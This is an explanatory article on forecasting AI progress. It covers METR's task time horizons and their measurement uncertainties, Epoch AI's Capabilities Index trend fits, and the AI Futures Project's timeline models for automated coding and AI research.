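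The faster horizons double, the sooner the higher-reliability horizons catch up to a given task length. With a doubling time of seven months, the 80% horizon in Ord's model reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about six months in Ord's model and eight months on METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. If the 99% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that length roughly two years after the 50% horizon on either curve.

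The November tests also covered work that depends on judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a work week on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a week of research planning.

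### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine benchmarks using published scores and human times, many of them estimates. For benchmarks with results for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR fits both the horizon and the slope. For those with only an overall score, it assumes a slope of 0.6 and finds the horizon that would produce that score.

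This assumption can cause large errors near a benchmark's ceiling. Suppose every task takes people 30 minutes and a model scores 95%. Its horizon is 15 hours if the slope is 0.6, but 2.7 hours if the slope is 1.2. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a slope well above 0.6. When METR used only overall scores, its estimate of the horizon for OpenAI's o4-mini was much too long.

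In mid-2025, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, math contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time was about four months, in the middle of that range, so the fast growth METR had measured doesn't seem to be peculiar to the tasks it chose.

Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Poor tools may be part of the reason, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures on one of the two benchmarks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

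These doubling times also depend on how researchers estimate the time people need for each task. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of only about 70 days. Its time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, and they seem too short, especially for the easiest problems. Weak models mostly solve easy problems, so their horizons come out too short, which makes growth look faster than it was.

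For some benchmarks, a time horizon makes no sense because longer tasks aren't much harder for models. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. This implies a slope of roughly 0.15 for the curve relating success to video length, and METR excludes a benchmark if most models have slopes below 0.25. Extending the curve would give Gemini a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is less useful to know than the two percentages. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty on a set of freelance programming jobs, where o1's success had no significant relation to how much a job paid.

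Models seem to do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but to improve at a similar rate on both. Kwa and colleagues found this pattern after rating their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work difficult, such as limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent is working. All of these tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison leaves out much of what makes real work messy.

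In cybersecurity, the 14-hour horizon from AISI's July 2026 results is for an 80% success rate, so it isn't directly comparable with METR's usual 50% horizons. The equivalent 50% horizon is about 43 hours if the failure rate is constant, or about 70 hours if success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

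## How far time horizons can be trusted

A time horizon can mislead because the estimate may be imprecise, because equal increases in the time tasks take humans may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI, and because success on METR's tasks may not carry over to real work. The evidence is strongest for the trend on tasks like METR's, weaker for the horizon of any one recent model, and weakest for performance on real work.

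### How precise the estimates are

METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the task suite has few very long tasks and the times humans need for many of those are guesses. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the data barely limit the upper end of the interval.

In March 2026, just after correcting an error in its analysis, METR examined how much its results depend on that analysis. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Most of a strong model's results are on tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the error therefore shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or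 a little over a month of progress if horizons double every four months.

The logistic curve can be too flat even without the penalty. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as much against the fit as one where it predicts 50%, so these rare failures flatten the fitted curve. METR showed the effect by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, which lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

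The 80% horizons also have a weakness, which METR (2026) explained in January: the curve has only two constants, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower the 50% horizons by up to 35%.

The table shows what several changes to the analysis do to Opus 4.6.

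| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 12.0 hours |
| Same slope for every model | 8.4 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours |

Of the curves METR tried, the one with the same slope for all models best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer the 8.4-hour estimate to the 12-hour one.

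About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 always solved one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR found no sign of memorized answers to the research problems and thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

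The correction in the table adjusts for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. Averaging three attempts narrows this to a factor of about 1.8. For tasks whose length METR's staff had to guess, the factor is 4. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if chance inflated its time.

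To estimate the effect, METR added artificial errors to the human times, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to times with no errors. This procedure is shaky because adding about as much error as the data already contains had effects on the horizon ranging from no change to a 150% increase.

ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the human times in November 2026 and found a bias in the other direction. METR's task lengths leave out people who tried and failed, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If the same increase applied to the 8.4 hours in the table, Opus 4.6 would return to between 11 and 12 hours.

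The reanalysis also included the uncertainty in how long each task takes a person, which METR's intervals leave out, and this made the horizon intervals 14% wider. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. For Opus 4.6, that gives a range of 5 to 28 hours.

Doubling times changed by less than 10%. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks would affect them much. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons are growing faster than METR's chart shows.

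### Whether equal steps are equally hard

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, using its data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time t with a flexible function of it, f:

log odds of success = a − b × f(log2 t)

Here a is a model's ability and b is a slope that all models share. The function f is a spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces. It can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, but it can't fall.

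A second version uses item response theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and estimates a separate difficulty for each task. Each difficulty is the sum of f(log2 t), an amount shared by similar tasks, and an amount specific to that task. It also takes into account that a model's attempts at the same task usually end the same way. In 83% of cases, a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every one. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

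The fitted curves of difficulty against human time are nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by leaving out about a fifth of the task groups at a time and predicting the results on them. Both versions predicted better than a straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the length of Opus 4.6's horizon remains uncertain.

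The flat stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, has little effect on the long-run trend. Horizons doubled about 14 times between GPT-2 (2 seconds) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), and four of those doublings fall in the flat stretch. Even if those four required no improvement, ten would remain. The flat stretch affects shorter trends more. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so a trend line that begins with GPT-4 in 2023 starts on the flat stretch, where a small change in ability moves the horizon a lot.

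Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of each model's ability, on a suitable scale, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

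Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours. A second range where difficulty barely rises with length would make time horizons jump with little real improvement, and a range where it rises steeply would make progress seem to stall. This uncertainty affects the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026.

The growth rate also depends on how reliable a model has to be. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the length of the longest tasks that a model completes at least as reliably as the people METR timed. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

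Most of this difference comes from the shape of the two success curves. People's success falls slightly more slowly with task length than a model's, with a slope of about 0.45 on METR's data, against 0.6 for a typical model. Because the slopes are so similar, shifting one curve moves their crossing point a long way. Each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by 0.6/(0.6 − 0.45), or four doublings. With a human slope of 0.40 it would be three doublings, and with 0.50 it would be six, so the 1.9-month estimate depends heavily on the human slope.

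### The case against the graph

Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's chart. One of his objections is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR partly concedes. For example, the tasks involve no other agents, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. On the messier half of METR's longer tasks, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. But those models are now old, and the trend was similar on messy and tidy tasks.

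Witkin also suspects that models have seen many of the answers in training. He matched 35 groups of tasks to METR's notes on this risk and found 11 with public solutions and another 10 where the tasks themselves were public. METR's comparison of public and private tasks only partly addresses this concern, because METR counts far fewer tasks as public than Witkin does.

Witkin's strongest criticism concerns the times people took to complete the tasks. METR found most of these people through its staff's professional contacts, and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but gave the speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. Most could therefore earn more by working slowly, though Witkin has no measurement of how much this lengthened the times.

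There is better evidence that unfamiliarity with the tasks slowed people down. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, since reading time makes a task longer without making it much harder for an AI.

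METR did not comment to Transformer, which published the essay. Fox says in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the METR paper's authors has answered criticism of the method and believes the central findings withstand it. The METR paper argues that the trend would still matter if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten. A constant error of that size equals 3.3 doublings, so it would delay any given horizon by 13 months if horizons double every four months, and by 23 months if they double every seven.

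Witkin replies that the error probably varies with task length. Specialists might do the long tasks much faster than METR's recruits did, but they could save little time on a one-minute task. Suppose the one-minute times are right, but a task recorded as ten hours would take a specialist only one. Growth from 1 minute to 10 hours is 9.2 doublings, while growth from 1 minute to 1 hour is 5.9. Growth would still be exponential, but a doubling time of four months would become just over six. ErnestScribbler's untested bias would instead shorten the doubling time, and METR would need to time more people on the same tasks to find out which effect is larger.

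METR can also cite its comparison of nine benchmarks, although it called the individual results noisy. In a reply to readers on Transformer, Witkin objected that these benchmarks share the same faults: many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are no more realistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on them. He is right that nine such benchmarks are weaker evidence than nine independent ones. But METR's recruits and their pay can't explain the growth in time horizons on benchmarks that didn't use those recruits.

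Witkin's criticisms are a good reason not to read "12 hours" as the time an experienced employee would need. They do much less to weaken the claim that models are quickly getting better at longer tasks of this kind.

### Work that needs judgment

AI-designed evaluations are getting better, although METR's staff found none of them useful in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can meet METR's quality standard even if its researchers wouldn't use it.

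A few ratings like these show that models have improved, but they don't give a doubling time. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In February 2026, a senior researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over his tasks to AI, which failed at all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October, based on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and graders judge their work by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average.

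A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a 17-point gap that a forecast based only on ECI would have missed because the two models have nearly the same ECI.

These percentages are shares of criteria met rather than success rates, so they can't be compared directly with time horizons. Work that meets 82% of the criteria may be something a person can fix in an hour, or its central idea may be wrong and they have to start again. If Epoch had counted only work that fully met its standard, as METR's pass-or-fail scoring does, all six models would have scored zero. The test also covers a single organization, whose work involves an unusual amount of research and writing.

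Time horizons don't show how much time a model saves. METR says that to work this out, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for results, checking them and writing code themselves. A model that fails less often may still take up as much of people's time if its remaining mistakes are harder to find.

### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how well their models do work that employees assign them. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on such work than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check.

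Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap using figures from OpenAI and Google. He converted the ECI scores of the companies' models into the 80% time horizons that METR's trend would predict. The predictions were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

Naam also gives larger ratios. He estimates that the best model available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. By his figures, the internal horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

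The 26.7-hour estimate comes from ECI scores, not from a METR measurement, and it looks too high. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 70 minutes. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double every month and a half, more than twice as fast as the doubling every 3.6 months reported in November.

The 33-fold gap is more credible because it compares the same models on both sides. Multiplying the internal horizon of 12 minutes by 33 gives a predicted horizon of 6.6 hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a work week. Since 80% horizons are usually 4 to 6 times shorter, Astra's would be 7 to 10 hours. This is close to 6.6 hours, so the ECI conversion gives a plausible result here.

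METR's horizons and the companies' may not measure the same thing. METR's human times come from people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in a test on METR's own software. If the companies' figures use the time an employee who knows the code would need, this difference alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

Some of the assigned tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. METR keeps a task only if it passes quality checks, but employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done or that depend on information the model doesn't have. Even a small share of such tasks shortens an 80% horizon a lot. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times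 shorter. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon.

Together, these two differences could account for nearly all of the 33-fold gap, even if METR made no mistakes. The gap still matters to a company that wants to replace an experienced employee, because the model would have to do that employee's work, including handling vague requests and unfamiliar code. The internal figures are the better guide for this purpose. METR's figures are closer to what a model can do with a well-specified task that would otherwise go to a new contractor.

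Naam's claim about growth is a bigger challenge to METR's trend. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A constant-factor difference between the two measures can't explain this, because both would then double at the same rate.

But if horizons double every 3.6 months, they should grow by a factor of only 2.2 in four months, and a moderate error in either estimate could hide much of that growth. Employees may also assign harder tasks as they come to trust the models, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length. OpenAI could distinguish slow progress from harder requests by running its June and October models on the same set of employees' tasks.

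## From a fitted curve to a crossing date

To forecast when AI will reach a given score, a forecaster chooses a set of past models, fits a curve to their scores and finds the date at which the curve reaches the given score. The choice of models and curve can move that date by years.

### The ECI trend and a threshold of 160

The September 2026 trend from Epoch AI covers the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record when they came out, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI fits a straight line by least squares, which finds the starting value and slope with the smallest total squared error. The line is roughly

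ECI = 150.1 + 14.2 × (years since August 7, 2025)

To reach 160, it has to rise another 9.9 points after August 7, 2025. At 14.2 points a year, that takes 0.70 years, so the crossing date is about April 20, 2026.

The 13 models typically miss the line by about 1.2 points. Epoch AI therefore draws a band that should contain the next record-setting model with 90% probability. The band's upper edge reaches 160 in early January 2026 and its lower edge in early July, so the forecast is a range of about six months. A simple rule connects the two kinds of error:

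error in date ≈ error in level / slope

On this line, an error of one ECI point shifts the date by 26 days. The older line for non-reasoning models rises 6.4 points a year, so the same error shifts its date by 57 days.

An error in the slope matters more the further ahead the threshold is. The 13 models center on September 2025, when the line is at about 151. If the true slope were 10% lower, the line would reach 160 less than a month later than with the fitted slope, and 200 almost five months later.

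GPT-5.5 Pro came out on April 23, 2026 with an ECI of 161.7, three days after the line reached 160. This close match overstates how well the line forecasts, because GPT-5.5 Pro is one of the 13 models used to fit it. A line fitted only to the nine record-holders from 2024 and 2025 reaches 160 around May 21, four weeks after the actual crossing. Even that line has a slight advantage over a real forecast, because later test results helped to set the ECIs of those nine models. The crossing itself is also uncertain, since the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9 and its true ECI may be below 160.

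### Record-holders or all models

A line fitted to record-holders estimates when the first model will reach a score, while a line fitted to all models estimates when a typical new model will, which is usually much later. The twelve models in Epoch AI's data from July 2026 have an average ECI of 154.7, a level the frontier line had reached in early December 2025. The average also depends on what developers choose to release, so it falls if they release more small, cheap models, even if no developer has become less capable.

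Fitting only record-holders probably places the line a little too high, because a model whose score happens to come out too high is more likely to set a record. This bias hardly affects the slope if it stays about the same size over time. The fit also gives every record-holder equal weight, even GPT-5 Pro, which beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points.

Another problem is that the line is fitted only to records, so periods without one don't affect it. No model in the September data beat the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had scored on June 9, but by September 1 the line had risen to 165.2, almost three points above the record. The line predicts how high a new record-holder will score if one comes out on a given date, but not whether one will come out. The 13 records came 53 days apart on average, so the actual crossing can easily be weeks away from the date the line gives.

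### How Epoch AI calculates the band

The ECIs are themselves estimates, so Epoch AI uses 500 alternative sets of them, each from a resampled version of the data. It fits a new line to each set and averages the 500 predictions:

P(next record is at most x on date t) = average of F((x − a − b × t) / s)

a and b are the starting value and slope of one of the 500 lines, and s is the typical distance between that line and its models. F is the cumulative Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has fatter tails to account for the small number of models.

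Suppose there were only two refits, with lines at 165 and 168 on the date in question and s equal to 1.2 in both. The first gives a 94% chance that the next record will be at most 167, and the second gives 21%. The combined probability is the average, about 58%. The band runs from the value where the combined probability is 5% to the value where it is 95%.

If the 13 central ECIs were exact, scatter around the line would extend the band only about 2 points to either side. The actual band is about 6 points wide in mid-2025 and 10 points wide by January 1, 2027, because the 500 lines spread apart. It is also lopsided, with its upper edge 6.4 points above the central line and its lower edge 3.7 points below it on the later date.

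All 500 refits are straight lines, so the band covers uncertainty about the scores and the slope but not the possibility that the trend will bend.

### The forecast for 170

The central line reaches an ECI of 170 around January 2, 2027. The band's upper edge reaches 170 in mid-August 2026, and its lower edge would reach it in about April 2027 if it kept its latest slope.

By November 2026, Epoch AI had reported an ECI of 174 for both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. AI had therefore reached 170 well before the central date but within the band. The score of 174 is more surprising, because the upper edge of the band passes that level only in mid-November. Under the September trend, a new record had roughly a 5% chance of being that high.

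Part of the surprise may come from changes to the index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a single fit produces all the values, so new results can shift a model's ECI even when its own scores haven't changed. Barry and Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in September, but Epoch AI put it at 169 in a November post. If Claude Fable 5.2 had gained the same three points from re-estimation, its 174 would be 171 on the September scale, well inside the band. The shift may differ from model to model, so this is only a rough correction.

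A forecaster who wants to check a prediction later should save the data and the fitting method, then place new models on the old scale. Otherwise the threshold can move between the forecast and the result.

### Curves with the same past

Whether a trend is a straight line depends on the unit. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR time horizon. If that still held, a linear rise of 14.2 ECI points a year would be the same trend as an exponential rise in the time horizon, measured in hours, with a doubling time of about four months.

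For time horizons, METR compared a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola on models released from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. A straight line adds the same number of hours each year, which is far too slow for recent models if it is right for early ones. A hyperbola has the form

horizon = K / (t0 − t)

and goes to infinity at the date t0. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a very strong acceleration that the data didn't show.

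On logarithmic axes, a broken power law is a series of straight segments that meet at bends. Each bend adds at least two constants, one for its position and one for the new slope. The two ECI lines, for non-reasoning and reasoning models, are similar but are plotted against time and also allow a jump. Such curves describe past changes well but can't predict the next one. For example, the non-reasoning line, extended beyond GPT-4.5, reaches an ECI of 160 only in December 2028, more than two and a half years after GPT-5.5 Pro did.

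Even a slight bend matters for distant thresholds. The table shows three curves fitted to the same 13 reasoning models.

| Curve | Typical miss | Reaches 170 | Reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope falls by 1.1 points a year, each year | 1.3 points | Late January 2027 | October 2029 |
| Constant slope | 1.2 points | Early January 2027 | February 2029 |
| Slope rises by 2.6 points a year, each year | 1.2 points | Mid-November 2026 | Late May 2028 |

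The past scores give hardly any reason to choose between these curves. The curves reach 170 about ten weeks apart, but they reach 200 more than 16 months apart. The curve with the rising slope came closest to the November results, but those results are weak evidence for it because they come from two new models on a revised scale.

### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

A logistic curve adds a ceiling to exponential growth. METR doesn't use one for time horizons because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. The formula shows why. If K is the ceiling, then

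logistic value = exponential value × (1 − logistic value / K)

Suppose the latest model has a horizon of 12 hours. At that point, a logistic curve is 1% below the matching exponential if its ceiling is 1,200 hours, and 10% below if its ceiling is 120 hours. Even the 10% gap is too small to detect, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is far wider.

The next table starts each curve at 12 hours and gives it an early doubling time of four months.

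| Ceiling | Time to reach 40 hours | Time to reach 100 hours | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 1,200 hours | 7 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| 120 hours | 9 months | 22 months | Never |

With any of these curves, a forecaster could be nearly right about when scores will cross the first threshold but completely wrong about the last. As in the four-choice example, the ceiling can be measured only once growth slows, and by then scores have passed most of the interesting thresholds.

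For an ordinary benchmark, the forecaster at least knows that the score can't exceed 100%. Time horizons and the ECI have no such limit.

### From time horizons to automated coding

The AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research. It became known for *AI 2027* (2025), in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe a scenario where this happens in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

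*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's December 2025 model, which predicts when AI will reach several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model's date for full automation of coding is three to five years later than the earlier model's, in large part because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation.

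The AI Futures Project's model forecasts effective compute. To estimate how much an Automated Coder needs, the researchers extrapolated METR's time horizons to a required length, which they had to choose by judgment. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one and assumed a shorter doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

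They also had to decide whether horizons grow faster than exponentially. One argument that they do is that an AI that could do tasks of any length as reliably as people would have an infinite horizon by some definitions. If AI can reach that point with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings must get closer together instead of coming at equal intervals.

A common way to model this is to make each doubling take a fixed fraction less time than the last. If the first takes D months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, then

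time for n doublings = D × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

With D at four months and r at 10%, the total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings the threshold requires.

A simplified forecast shows how much this matters. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. Starting from there, and counting a work-year as 2,000 hours, the dates are:

| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
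|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | September 2029 | May 2028 |
| 3 work-years | March 2030 | July 2028 |

Tripling the required horizon adds only 1.6 doublings, which take six months on the exponential curve and two months on the faster one. The choice of curve changes the date by 16 to 20 months. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the one-year horizon would arrive around December 2028. The horizon data so far are too noisy to show which value is right.

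In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call both problems huge weaknesses of the method. They say it is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other methods in August 2026. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

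They prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The threshold is easier to defend here because uplift is closer to what the milestone means. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The current uplift is a much bigger source of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study of software developers, would push the date back to spring 2030. METR thought the study's estimates were too low because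 developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the researchers found somewhat encouraging, but their overall forecasts differed a lot. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was in 2070.

### The November 2026 update

Three months later, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace led the group to forecast much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI assistance alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. This matches METR's figures, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, for a total of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

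The update's main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the best human researchers and no AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They reached this view with several methods:

| Method | Forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
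| Exponential growth in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much speedup each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

Research taste means skill at choosing which experiments to run. The first method assumes that the recent pace continues unchanged, so its date doesn't depend on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The full model includes that loop. The researchers ran it many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that reproduced the 1.7-fold speedup in November. When they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later, because growth between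 the two months was slower in the remaining runs than in a typical run.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. The November speedup was very unlikely under the model, so the date comes from a small and unusual fraction of the model's runs. If the model was wrong about how research speeds up, selecting the runs that match one observation doesn't correct the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

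The agreement between the other methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, since several use data or staff reports from the same company, and the METR report was the biggest single influence on the authors. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at only about 65% of the pace in "AI 2027", a figure later revised to 75%.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

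Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the update gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

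His other main objection is that researchers would have to speed up by an implausible amount. In Cotra's model, algorithms need a two- to threefold speedup, and labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. After months of new ideas getting harder to find, she now puts the requirement at about ten times, which is close to the 12-fold speedup in the polls of Anthropic's staff.

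Tadepalli works in the other direction and calculates that even a 7-fold speedup would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trades, the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's compute. This implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times for researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

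The OpenAI answers probably understate the effect, as Tadepalli also suspects. They compare frontier AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so they leave out the help GPT-5.2 already gave. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. Still, people's views on a concrete trade seem more informative than their guesses at a multiple, and the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too large to ignore.

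Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects, 1.24 from experiment compute and 1.12 from AI, gives progress about 1.4 times as fast. This is well below METR's main estimate of 1.9, but it equals the estimate Lorica reports when the comparison includes models from other labs. The evidence is therefore consistent with a much smaller role for AI than the update assumes.

The update's straight-line forecast partly answers this criticism, because it assumes only that the recent pace will continue, whatever caused it. But the cause affects whether the pace can continue. If the pace came from a rapid expansion of experiment compute, Anthropic would have to keep expanding that compute just as quickly to sustain it.

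Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The authors give this step a 35 to 65% chance of happening before 2028. It may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's report is about AI research and contains no evidence on this step either way.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically, the same sensitivity the horizon table shows.

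### What a threshold stands for

A score can mark a real capability only if models above it can do something that models below it can't. Neither 160 nor 170 on the ECI is such a score. In Hong's test, neither of the two models with an ECI of 174 met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task. An ECI of 174 is therefore not enough to meet that standard, and because no model has passed, the ECI that would be enough is unknown.

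METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, even though time horizons seem easier to interpret. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. When METR judged work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, AI agents succeeded much less often. AI could reach a one-year horizon on clearly defined tasks well before an Automated Coder arrives.

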